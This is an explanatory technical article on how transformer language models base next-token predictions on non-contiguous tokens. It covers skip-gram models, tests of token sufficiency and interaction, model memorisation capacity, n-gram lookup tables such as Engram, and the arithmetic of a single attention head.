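# Non-contiguous token dependencies in transformer next-token prediction

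## What does it mean for a prediction to depend on separated tokens?

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given all the tokens before it, which are called the context. Tokens are words or parts of words. In English most tokens correspond closely to words, and the examples here treat every word as one token. For a context x₁…xₙ, the model returns the next-token distribution p(t | x₁…xₙ), which gives a probability for every token t in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might have a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33.

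Most large language models are decoder-only transformers, neural networks in which the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. Attention heads bring in information from these positions. At position i, a head takes the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ of a vector for the current token (the query, qᵢ) and a vector for each token up to and including it (the key, kⱼ), then divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into weights αᵢⱼ that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted sum Σ αᵢⱼvⱼ, where vⱼ is a third vector, the value, holding the information token j contributes. The sum runs over every position up to i, so a head can give a large weight to a distant token and very little to the tokens in between.

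The softmax never returns exactly zero, so in the standard design every token in the context has at least a slight influence on the prediction. The answer to whether a prediction depends on a given token is therefore always yes, and a useful answer requires a more specific question.

In "The keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. The singular noun "cabinet" is closer to the verb but does not determine its form. Linguists call such a noun an agreement attractor because speakers sometimes mistakenly make the verb agree with it and say "is".

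### N-gram models and models with gaps

Early statistical models such as n-gram models predict a word from only the n−1 words before it. This relies on the assumption, named after the mathematician Andrey Markov, that earlier words don't matter. After "the keys to the old cabinet", a trigram model (n = 3) estimates p(are | old cabinet) by dividing the number of times "old cabinet are" occurs in its training corpus by the number of times "old cabinet" occurs. It will usually give "is" a higher probability. A 6-gram model's context includes "keys", but one more adjective before "cabinet" would put the noun out of range again. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) concludes that no n-gram model with a fixed n can capture agreement, because any number of words can come between a subject and its verb.

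As Jurafsky and Martin recount, Markov used the previous one or two letters in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* to predict whether the next would be a vowel or a consonant. Claude Shannon applied n-grams to English words in 1948, and from 1956 Noam Chomsky argued that such models could not fully account for what people know about grammar. Many linguists then ignored statistical modelling for decades, but engineers in speech recognition took it up again because it worked.

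Increasing n in an n-gram model has limited benefit because long sequences seldom recur. In *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, Goodman (2001) trained models on up to 284 million words of business news and measured the average number of bits per word needed to encode unseen text using each model. On the full corpus, a 6-gram model needed 0.02 fewer bits per word than a 5-gram model, and a 7-gram model needed 0.01 fewer than the 6-gram model.

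When a sequence is missing from the training data, a back-off model uses a shorter suffix, the unbroken run of most recent words. If "keys to the old cabinet are" has no count, the model looks up "to the old cabinet are", then "the old cabinet are", and so on. It always drops the most distant word first, which here is "keys", the only word that determines whether the verb is singular or plural.

Skipping models can drop a word from the middle of the context, whereas ordinary back-off drops the earliest words first. Goodman's example is the phrase "Show John a good time", in a corpus that contains "Show Stan a good time" but never mentions John. Back-off falls back to "John a good" and then to "a good", after which "time" is not especially likely. A model that conditions on "show", a gap, and "a good" gives "time" a high probability, since the next word doesn't depend on the name.

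*Skip-gram Language Modeling Using Sparse Non-negative Matrix Probability Estimation* (2014) specifies each such feature by three numbers: how many remote words it keeps, how many it skips, and how many adjacent words it keeps. In "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog", the (1, 2, 3) feature for predicting "dog" is "brown", a skip of two, then "over the lazy". In the cabinet sentence, the (1, 3, 1) feature for the verb is "keys", a skip of three, then "cabinet". A variant leaves out the exact size of the gap, so that "keys to the cabinet" and "keys to the old cabinet" share their counts. With no limits on the three numbers, the total size of the features grows with the fifth power of sentence length. The simplest related feature is the gappy bigram, a pair of words with a gap allowed between them, such as "keys … are". *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams*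 (2014) builds skipping into the smoothing method, so that the model can fall back by skipping words in the context as well as by shortening it.

Cache models use text from further back, but they use less of the information in it. They raise the probability of words that have already occurred in the same document, because a writer who has used a word is likely to use it again. In Goodman's tests, a cache was the most useful single addition at small and medium training sizes. A cache would make "keys" more likely later in the document but would not help predict "are".

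### Need, sufficiency and joint action

Saying that a model "uses" separated tokens may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another.

In the weakest sense, a prediction depends on separated tokens if it needs a distant token. We can test this by changing "keys" to "key", keeping every other token the same, and checking whether probability moves from "are" to "is". If it does, the distant token matters. The test doesn't measure how many other tokens also matter.

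A different claim is that a non-contiguous subset of the context is sufficient, meaning that the prediction hardly changes when the other tokens are removed. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from GPT-2, a 2019 transformer. In a news sentence about the death penalty that begins "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the", the model could predict the next word, "constitutionality", from "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the", and "on Tuesday" added nothing to the prediction.

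A token can be needed for a prediction without being sufficient for it. "Keys" is needed to choose "are" over "is", but it does not by itself determine that a verb comes next, since "The keys" could just as well continue with "to". A subset of tokens can also be sufficient even if it includes a token that isn't needed. In "These keys to the old cabinet are", both "these" and "keys" mark the plural, so a subset with either one might be sufficient, in which case the prediction strictly needs neither.

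The formal version goes as follows. Let S be a set of positions in the context x, and x_S the tokens at those positions. S is sufficient at threshold ε if

D( p(· | x), p(· | x_S) ) ≤ ε,

where D is a measure of distance between two distributions, for instance total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over the whole vocabulary. Vafa and colleagues use a coarser test, that the most probable token stays the same. Suppose the full context gives "are" a probability of 0.9, while a subset gives it 0.3 with every rival below 0.2. The subset passes their test, though the total variation is at least 0.6. Results under the two criteria are not interchangeable.

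The full context is always sufficient, so a smallest sufficient subset always exists. Finding it is computationally intractable in general, and in practice researchers approximate it. Adding tokens to a sufficient subset can also make it insufficient. For example, a model may favour "are" after "The keys" but not after "The keys cabinet".

*Short-Context Dominance* (2025) defines "minimal context length" as the smallest number of final tokens a model needs to predict the actual next token with a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's. In the cabinet sentence, any suffix that includes the plural noun contains at least five words, regardless of how much "to", "the" and "old" contribute. The measure therefore shows how far back a dependency reaches, but not whether the prediction depends on all five words or only two of them.

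*TokenGate* (2026) prunes a long prompt to a small budget of context tokens, between 64 and 1,024 in the samples it displays. In each sample, the kept tokens included some from each tenth of the context, so no short suffix would contain them all. But not every kept token is useful. On a test that hides a single relevant sentence in a long text, the method kept that sentence as one unbroken span, but it also kept fragments such as "-haired" and "Lisp", which are very unlikely to have helped with the answer.

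The third claim, and the strongest, is that several separated tokens act jointly: their effect together is not the sum of their separate effects. In an illustration by Vafa and colleagues, the word "bark" has a probability of 0.04 after "The" and "dogs", 0.13 after "hungry" and "dogs", and 0.41 after "loud" and "dogs". It looks like a joint effect. To establish one, though, an experimenter needs four measurements: the score with both tokens, with each alone, and with neither. Writing f for the score, the interaction of tokens a and b is

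f(a, b) − f(a) − f(b) + f(neither).

The illustration has no figure for "loud" without "dogs", so "loud" might favour "bark" just as much on its own.

Whether two tokens interact can depend on the scale used to score the prediction, so a claim that they act jointly should state the scale. Suppose a word has a probability of 1% with neither token, 10% with either one, and 55% with both. On the probability scale, each token alone adds 9 points, so their separate effects would raise the probability to 19%, and the remaining 36 points are interaction. On the log-odds scale (the logarithm of p/(1−p)), which is closer to the one on which a transformer adds up evidence, the interaction is exactly zero, because each token alone multiplies the odds by 11 and the two together multiply them by 11 × 11 = 121.

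### Removing the other tokens

The definition of sufficiency uses p(t | x_S), but an ordinary language model learns from complete contexts and gives only p(t | x). Obtaining p(t | x_S) therefore requires a procedure for removing the tokens outside S. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) treats the choice of procedure as separate from which output to measure and how to summarise the results. This choice can determine whether S counts as sufficient.

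The most direct way to test whether a prediction depends on certain tokens is to delete them. But deleting "to the old" from "The keys to the old cabinet" leaves the odder phrase "The keys cabinet" and moves "cabinet" three places to the left. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) avoids deletion because removing tokens shifts the positions of others and may require retokenizing the text.

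Keeping the original positions and feeding in only the chosen tokens can also produce bad predictions, because such inputs are unlike anything in training. When Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-2 the single token "the" at any position but the first, its top prediction for the next word was "the" again, which no English text supports. Further training on contexts with words randomly dropped fixed this, but the model being studied was then slightly different from the original.

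Replacing a token with a stand-in keeps the sentence's length intact, but researchers disagree about how much it distorts the results. Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, object that a fixed replacement value produces sentences outside the training distribution, which leads to misleading explanations. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) acknowledges that every method has weaknesses, but argues that a dedicated mask token removes a word's meaning without such artefacts. That seems optimistic for a model trained without the mask token.

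Another approach keeps the text unchanged and blocks attention to the unwanted tokens. The softmax then spreads their weight over the remaining tokens, which strengthens those tokens' influence. Information can also leak through other positions. The vector at "cabinet" may already carry information from "keys", and blocking "keys" only at the final step leaves that information in place. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) neglects such effects as second-order, an approximation that suits some dependencies better than others. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* instead blocks every position from attending to the hidden token.

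To marginalise is to average over everything that could have stood in the gap. For a three-token sequence with the middle one unknown,

p(x₃ | x₁) = Σₖ p(x₃ | x₁, x₂ = k) · p(x₂ = k | x₁).

Kim and colleagues recommend averaging over all the ways of filling the missing places, which is the only one of these procedures that follows from the laws of probability alone. The number of terms grows exponentially, reaching Vᵐ for m missing tokens and a vocabulary of V. When the prediction is averaged over all the ways of filling the four places after "The keys", the next word need not be a verb, so "The keys" is unlikely to be sufficient. If the same four words are deleted instead, "are" becomes a fair guess. Neither result is wrong, but the two procedures measure different things, so *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) advises comparing methods only under identical perturbations.

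### The language, the counts and the model

A dependency can exist in the grammar of a language, in the statistics of a training corpus, or in the computation of a particular model. Grammatical agreement shows how much these can differ.

In English, a verb agrees with its subject at any distance, but running text rarely distinguishes this rule from agreement with the nearest noun. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) reports that 95% of agreement cases in Wikipedia contain no attractor (a noun between the subject and verb that differs from the subject in number), and only 0.25% contain three or more. A model that had learned only to make the verb agree with the nearest noun would therefore be right at least 95% of the time.

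Early neural models illustrate this. Linzen and colleagues tested LSTMs, networks that process a sentence word by word and keep a memory of what came before. An LSTM trained to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural erred in 0.83% of cases overall, but in 17.6% when four attractors intervened. An LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder cases. It had not learned the agreement rule, even though the language follows that rule and the corpus contained some evidence for it. Good average prediction did not guarantee correct agreement either. In a 2018 comparison, an early attention-only network predicted the average word better than a recurrent one but made three times as many agreement errors across four attractors.

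Those results no longer reflect what models can do. In *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026), all the transformer models tested got the basic agreement effect right. With phrases like "to the cabinet", the nearer noun also influenced them, as it does people. Speakers who hear "the key to the cabinets" often continue with "are", an error that *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) traces to experiments by Bock and Miller in 1991. So a model can choose the right verb because of "keys" while "cabinet", which is grammatically irrelevant to the verb, still shifts the probabilities.

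The gain from using separated words also depends on the amount of training text, so it doesn't measure a property of English alone. The gains from Goodman's skipping 5-grams peaked at around ten million words of training text and then shrank, presumably because more of the contiguous five-word sequences now appeared in that text.

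## Could a model store every sequence and what follows it?

One conceivable way to predict the next token is to look up the context in a table that stores a next-token distribution for every possible context. With such a table, no part of the context would need to count for more than another. But no model can hold a complete table for contexts longer than about two tokens, so models need another way to handle sequences that never occurred in training. Picking out a few separated tokens and ignoring the rest is one way, but there are others.

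### How many sequences are there?

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ different sequences of length n. With V = 50,000, roughly the size of GPT-2's vocabulary, there are 2.5 billion pairs, 1.25 × 10¹⁴ triples and about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens. Training corpora contain only a tiny fraction of these ten-token sequences. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. At most one ten-token sequence can begin at each position, so that corpus contains at most 1.5 × 10¹³ of them, or about one in every 6.5 × 10³³ possible sequences.

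The table below also gives the space needed to record one predicted token for each sequence, at log₂ 50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits per token.

| Length | Possible sequences | Largest share that 15 trillion tokens could contain | Space for one predicted token each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | all | 4.9 GB |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10¹⁴ | 12% | 244 TB |
| 5 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 6 × 10²³ bytes |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁴⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ bytes |

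A complete table is feasible for pairs of tokens but not for triples or longer sequences. Even for pairs, storing the full next-token distributions would require 1.25 × 10¹⁴ probabilities.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made this argument in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). They called the problem the curse of dimensionality, the general term for exponential growth in the number of cases as the number of variables increases. Here, each position in the sequence is a variable. In their example, a full table of probabilities for ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters.

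These totals overstate the difficulty because nearly all the sequences are gibberish. Information theory gives a more realistic count. If text carries H bits of information per token, there are about 2^(Hn) sequences of length n that a reader has any real chance of encountering. If H is 5 bits, a value chosen for illustration, there are around 10¹⁵ plausible ten-token sequences, which is still 75 times as many as the corpus could contain. For twenty tokens, there are around 10³⁰. The conclusion therefore still holds, but only for longer contexts. Short common phrases recur many times, and a table of those can be very useful.

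### How much can a model store?

The number of sequences matters only relative to a model's capacity, which is the amount of information about its training data that it can store. Morris and colleagues measured capacity by training small models with GPT-2's architecture on random 64-token sequences, with each token drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. These data contain no pattern, so a model can learn to predict them only by memorising them.

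Their information content is also known exactly. One token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits and a dataset of N sequences 704N. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode the dataset with the model's help, which is the sum of −log₂ p over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. The saving is the amount memorised:

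memorised bits = 704N − Σ (−log₂ p).

The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits levelled off at a total roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The plateau was about 3.6 bits per parameter across models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. One model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 random sequences. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers for the parameters doubled the space they occupied but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds on capacity, since training may not find the parameter values that store the most.

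Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) had earlier found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter in *Physics of Language Models*, using models of up to half a billion parameters. Their training texts were invented biographies that gave each person's date and city of birth, university, degree subject and employer. Apart from the name, the facts about one person carry about 47.6 bits. The researchers added up the prediction loss only on tokens that express names and facts, because a phrase such as "received mentorship and guidance from faculty members" contains no knowledge. Any capacity a model used for wording and grammar therefore didn't count, whereas every bit of a random string did.

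Measured capacity also depends on the amount of training. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 2 bits per parameter after training on each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 sequences in each, enough to show every member of a set of 36,000 more than 50,000 times. Much of the gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from differences in what counts as stored and how often it appears in training, though neither paper tests this directly. Allen-Zhu and Li calculated the lower figure from the loss, not through quantization (storing trained parameters with fewer bits), as Morris and colleagues describe. They tested quantization separately and found that reducing parameters to 8 bits left the capacity unchanged, while reducing them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter.

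Later measurements show that the constant isn't universal. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the random-data method to two-layer transformers that learned one random label for each four-token input, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) trained models on random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France", with up to 40,000 passes over the data and an extensive search for good training settings. These models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on all but the smallest datasets.

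Basareh and colleagues also report that the width a one-layer transformer needs, meaning the length of its internal vectors, grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. Each entity was a separate token, so the embedding table, which holds a vector for each token, grew with the dataset until it held 99% of all parameters. A model of width 19 could learn their largest dataset, 49,920 facts containing about 700,000 bits. Counting all its parameters, that is still about 2 bits per parameter. Counting only the 4,617 parameters outside the embedding table makes the capacity seem far larger, at 150 bits per parameter, which is more than a parameter can hold. A language model's vocabulary has a fixed size, so the model can't add storage in this way as its corpus grows.

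*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the estimates of Allen-Zhu and Li and of Morris and colleagues into a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters would store 252 billion bits, or about 32 GB, at 3.6 bits per parameter, and 17.5 GB at 2 bits. Both figures are extrapolations. The 3.6-bit figure is extrapolated a long way, because it comes from models that were at least 3,500 times smaller and learned random strings. Training on ordinary text may also leave less capacity for any particular content. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed one part useful text with seven parts junk, and showed each useful fact 100 times, the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20.

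Even on the higher estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model can store about one sixtieth of a bit for each of 15 trillion training tokens. It could hold a 4.9 GB table that gives one predicted next token for each pair of tokens, but the same table for triples would be more than 7,000 times the model's capacity.

### How many contexts can a transformer fit exactly?

There is also a limit on how many predictions a model's parameters can set independently. *Next-token prediction capacity* (Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis, 2024) defines a transformer's next-token prediction capacity as the largest n such that, for any n different contexts and any n target next-token distributions without zeros, some setting of the parameters reproduces all the targets exactly. The targets are distributions because a context rarely determines the next token. For example, "I like" may continue with "dogs" or "cats".

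A model with k parameters and a vocabulary of V tokens can match every combination of next-token distributions for at most k/(V − 1) sequences. The proof relies on counting dimensions. A distribution over V tokens has V − 1 free numbers, because its probabilities must add up to 1, so the possible combinations of n distributions form a space with n(V − 1) dimensions. If the model has fewer parameters than that, its outputs can't fill the space, just as a smooth curve can't fill a sheet of paper, and some combinations are out of reach.

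Madden and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order, so the limit is tight up to a constant factor. The lower bound holds even for a single-layer transformer. The proof shrinks each token's vector to a single number and shows that the attention step can still turn each of the n contexts into a different non-zero number. The feed-forward part of the layer expands these numbers into n linearly independent vectors. Solving linear equations then gives output weights that produce the desired distributions.

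The same construction works if a weighted average of the token vectors replaces attention. It is enough that different contexts lead to different internal values, so a transformer's ability to fit arbitrary contexts doesn't depend on selecting relevant tokens.

A model with 70 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can exactly match arbitrary next-token distributions for at most about 1.4 million contexts. The bound rises to around 2.8 million for distributions calculated from a finite corpus, because many of those targets are simpler. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains far more contexts than that. The model therefore can't have a separate, freely adjustable prediction for each context, and the same parameters must serve many contexts. It may still predict well in more than 1.4 million contexts, since real next-token distributions are far from arbitrary and an approximate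 match is usually good enough.

Basareh and colleagues cite a theorem that appears to contradict this. Kajitsuka and Sato proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, about √N parameters are enough to memorise N sequences with one label each. For 15 trillion sequences, that is only about 4 million parameters. One label is much less to store than a whole distribution, but the main difference is the precision of the parameters. N arbitrary yes-or-no labels contain N bits, so √N parameters must hold about √N bits each, which here is about 4 million bits per parameter. Real models commonly use 16-bit parameters, and the experiments suggest that they store a few bits in each.

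### Memorised text still fits

A model can still memorise a great deal of its training text. At 15.6 bits per token, 252 billion bits can hold 16 billion uncompressed tokens. For comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li put English Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words in early 2024. Compression would make room for more, because a model that can predict much of the text needs to store only what it can't predict. If that came to 2.5 bits per token, there would be room for 100 billion tokens, which is less than 1% of the corpus but would fill about a million books of average length.

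Whether a model uses its capacity this way depends on the training data. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with deduplicated web text. The models memorised individual passages until their capacity was full. On larger datasets, the models stored less about each passage and began to predict unseen text better. The researchers suggest that once a model can no longer store passages separately, it has to share information between them.

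On the largest datasets, the models could still complete some training passages word for word, but they completed unseen passages at almost exactly the same rate. These successes came from ordinary prediction, so a correct continuation doesn't prove that the model stored the passage. This result applies to text without duplicates. Real corpora repeat some passages many times, and models do reproduce some of those verbatim.

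### Other ways to handle unseen sequences

Most long contexts are new, so a model must base its predictions on something other than an exact record of them. Skipping tokens is one option, but several older methods work without skipping any.

When a sequence is missing from the corpus, an n-gram model can back off to a shorter suffix. It can also use smoothing, which reserves some probability for continuations the corpus doesn't contain and usually blends the estimates from long and short suffixes. With both methods, the model can assign a probability to any sequence, but it always relies on an unbroken run of recent words.

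Bengio and colleagues addressed the curse of dimensionality by sharing information between similar words. Their network represented each word by a vector of learned numbers, so that words with similar uses received similar vectors. In their example, training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" helps the model with "A dog was running in a room", because "cat" resembles "dog" and "walking" resembles "running". The network could handle contexts absent from its training data, although its input was still a fixed number of consecutive preceding words.

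Zhou, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Tensorizing Engram*, apply the idea of sharing directly to a table of n-grams. They calculate that a table with a vector of 4,096 numbers for every pair of tokens, from a vocabulary of only 30,000, needs 3.69 trillion parameters. Their method never builds the table. For each position in the n-gram, it learns a shorter vector for every token, and multiplies these vectors together number by number:

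b(x₁, …, xₙ) = A₁[x₁] ⊙ A₂[x₂] ⊙ … ⊙ Aₙ[xₙ],

where Aᵢ[xᵢ] is the vector for token xᵢ in position i and ⊙ stands for the multiplication. A further matrix converts the product to the required length. If R is the length of the short vectors and d that of the final ones, the number of parameters falls from Vⁿd to nVR + dR. For five-token sequences with R = 1,200, that is about 185 million instead of 10²⁶. An n-gram that never occurred in training still gets a meaningful vector, since its tokens have occurred in the same positions in other n-grams. When Zhou and colleagues added the method to an 18-layer language model, the number of bits needed per byte of unseen text fell from 1.086 to 1.071. Every n-gram in this scheme is an unbroken suffix, so the gain owes nothing to gaps.

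### Ignoring a position pools its counts

Skipping a token has an advantage that shows up directly in the counts. A model that ignores one position treats all contexts that differ only in that position as the same. Let c(a, k, b) be the number of times the tokens a, k and b occur in a row, and c(a, k, b, t) the number of times t comes next. Ignoring the middle token gives the estimate

p(t | a, –, b) = Σₖ c(a, k, b, t) / Σₖ c(a, k, b).

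Suppose a corpus contains "keys to the old cabinet" twice, "keys to the oak cabinet" three times and "keys to the new cabinet" once, but never "keys to the green cabinet". These counts are too small to estimate reliably what comes next, and the green cabinet has no estimate. Ignoring the adjective pools all six occurrences into one estimate that also applies to the green cabinet. The sampling error of an estimated probability falls with the square root of the count, so a hundred times as many occurrences make the error ten times smaller.

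Pooling makes predictions worse when the ignored token affects what comes next. A model that skips the middle word treats "is not guilty" and "is clearly guilty" as the same context, even though they should have different continuations. With word vectors, a model can pool over words that behave alike, such as "old" and "new", while still distinguishing "not" from "clearly".

Back-off, which shortens the context to a suffix, pools counts exactly as much as skipping a word in the middle does. In the five-word context "keys to the old cabinet", dropping either "old" or "keys" merges every 50,000 possible contexts into one, reducing the total from 3.1 × 10²³ to 6.25 × 10¹⁸. The size of the space therefore gives no reason to prefer a gap in the middle to a shorter suffix. The reason to skip "old" and keep "keys" is English grammar, and this calculation doesn't show whether a particular model has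 learned to use it.

### Tables of sequences that do occur

Lookup becomes practical once a table leaves out the sequences that never occur. In *Infini-gram* (2024), Jiacheng Liu and colleagues built n-gram models from 5 trillion tokens without fixing n in advance. Their system stores the corpus and a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. Sorting puts identical passages next to each other, so the system can quickly find all occurrences of a phrase of any length. To make a prediction, it finds the longest suffix of the context that occurs in the corpus and counts the tokens that followed it.

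On text written by people, the method's top-ranked token was correct 47% of the time, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model. Pure lookup can therefore handle a large part of next-token prediction, but it needs a lot of storage. At about 7 bytes per token, the index for 5 trillion tokens takes up 35 TB, a thousand times the estimated capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. The method is also still a form of back-off, so it drops distant words such as "keys" first.

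A more recent approach puts a table inside the transformer. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from Peking University and the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduces Engram, which looks up the last few tokens in a table and feeds the result into the network. This is meant to save work on names and stock phrases, which are fixed local patterns that an ordinary transformer uses several of its early layers to piece together every time they occur.

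At each position, Engram first replaces tokens with a standard form, so that variants such as "Apple" with and without a preceding space count as the same token. This shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23%. It then takes the last two tokens, the last three, and so on, up to a small maximum. A fixed formula, called a hash function, converts each of these suffixes into a row number in a table of limited size, where each row contains a learned vector. Since there are more suffixes than rows, unrelated suffixes sometimes share one. Engram therefore uses several hash functions for each suffix length, because two suffixes are unlikely to share a row under all of them. It joins the retrieved vectors end to end to form the memory vector e.

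So far the result depends on only the last few tokens. Engram then multiplies it by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the rest of the context:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d ).

Here h is the network's vector at the current position, W_K is a learned matrix, d is the length of the vectors, "norm" rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The module adds α W_V e to the network's state, where W_V is a second learned matrix. In the original design, a small filter also mixes in memory values from a few earlier positions. The formula resembles the formula for attention, where h is the query and the memory provides the key and value. Earlier attention layers have brought information from distant tokens into h, so those tokens can strengthen or suppress a memory that the nearest tokens selected.

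Cheng and colleagues tested Engram in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many alternative sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so most of their parameters are idle. The researchers kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token constant and varied how the idle parameters were split between experts and the memory table. Giving the table 20–25% of them worked best. In the larger of two test settings, this lowered the loss on unseen text from 1.7248 to 1.7109. Giving the table most of the idle parameters made predictions worse again. Some predictions evidently need computation over the context that a lookup of recent tokens can't replace.

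They then trained a 27-billion-parameter model with Engram and compared it with a model of the same size that used the same amount of compute but lacked Engram. Engram improved the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 3.4 points, and on the reasoning test BBH by 5.0. Some of the largest gains were in long texts. The score rose from 84.2 to 97.0 on a test of finding several items hidden in a long document, and from 77.0 to 89.0 on a test of keeping track of variables. Cheng and colleagues attribute these gains to lookups handling local patterns, which frees attention for distant parts of the context. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they measure what the model retrieves rather than how it uses its attention heads.

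DeepSeek has since used Engram in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model has Engram layers in two of its blocks and looks up suffixes of two, three and four tokens with eight hash functions each. The tables occupy 203 GB, or 40% of the stored model. Setting them to zero reduced the model's accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure people and works, from 52.4% to 15.6%. The answers remained well formed, but the facts were wrong. The drop shows how much the trained model relies on its tables, but a model trained without them might have stored the same facts elsewhere.

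Chen and colleagues also compressed the tables, and the results fit the capacity estimates fairly well. Storing each number in about 1 bit lowered PopQA accuracy by 3.9 points, while 2 bits lowered it by 0.9 and 3 bits by only 0.15. Most of what the tables contribute to accuracy on this benchmark evidently fits into 2 or 3 bits per parameter, though accuracy on one benchmark is a rough guide to stored information.

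The Chinese company Alibaba uses a similar table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which adds 51 billion parameters of n-gram vectors to a model with 125 billion. Its team reports less benefit than Cheng and colleagues do. According to *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), replacing some experts with n-gram tables while keeping the total size fixed slightly reduced the training loss but brought no clear improvement on benchmarks. Adding tables on top of the existing parameters helped more. The loss kept falling as the tables grew, from 1.585 without them to 1.526 with the largest, but many benchmark scores soon levelled off. The score on the mathematics test MATH rose from 32.5 to 37.4 with the smallest table but was 35.3 with the largest. Chinese-language knowledge was an exception and kept improving as the tables grew. The two teams used different models and training data, so their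 results don't show how much a table is worth at a fixed total size, but the case for adding one is stronger when memory is plentiful.

The gates in DeepSeek's model also show when a suffix is useful. They tend to be small for common phrases and large for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate is 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gate also depends on the words before the suffix. Chen and colleagues measured its strength as the sum of its squared values across the model's parallel branches. For the two-token suffix "a good", this was 0.0456 after "key to" and 0.0008 after "there is". The table returned the same row both times, but the earlier words changed the row's weight by a factor of roughly 7.5, which is the square root of the ratio between the two measurements.

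## How does one attention head link tokens across a gap?

An attention head can pick out a single token anywhere in the context and combine it with the current one, whereas the n-gram tables in DeepSeek's model always start from the last few tokens. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic worked out what such a head can compute. They began with transformers that have one attention layer and none of the usual feed-forward layers, which makes the whole calculation short enough to write out.

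### One head, step by step

Suppose a one-layer model has to predict the word after "The keys to the old cabinet". The head multiplies the vector for the current token, "cabinet", by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and multiplies the vector for each of the six tokens by another matrix, W_K, to get that token's key. A token's score is the scaled dot product of the query and its key. Suppose the score is 4 for "keys" and 0 for each of the other five tokens, including "cabinet" itself.

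The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, "keys" gets 54.6/59.6 of the attention, or 92%, and each other token gets 1.7%. The distance between "keys" and "cabinet" doesn't affect this calculation, but the number of competing tokens does. With fifty other tokens at score 0 instead of five, the share of "keys" would fall to 52%.

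Next, the head multiplies every token's vector by a third matrix, W_V, and averages the resulting values using the attention weights. A fourth matrix, W_O, turns this average into an update, which the model adds to the vector at "cabinet". The model then multiplies that vector by its output matrix, W_U, to get a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

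Because the model adds the head's update to what is already there, the head's effect on each logit is also additive. If full attention to "keys" would raise the logit of "are" by 3, then 92% of the attention raises it by about 2.75. That multiplies the odds of "are" by about 16 relative to any word whose logit the head doesn't change.

Real heads can use word order, which this example ignores. Elhage and colleagues' models add a signal for each token's position before computing queries and keys. A few of their heads attended mainly to the current or preceding token, regardless of which token it was. When position hardly affects the scores, a head responds to "keys" across a gap of two words or ten, much like the skipping n-gram models that ignore the exact size of the gap.

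### Two tables for each head

The four matrices always act in the same two pairs, so Elhage and colleagues multiplied each pair out. With W_E for the matrix that holds the token vectors, and leaving position aside, the results are

QK = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E  and  OV = W_U W_O W_V W_E.

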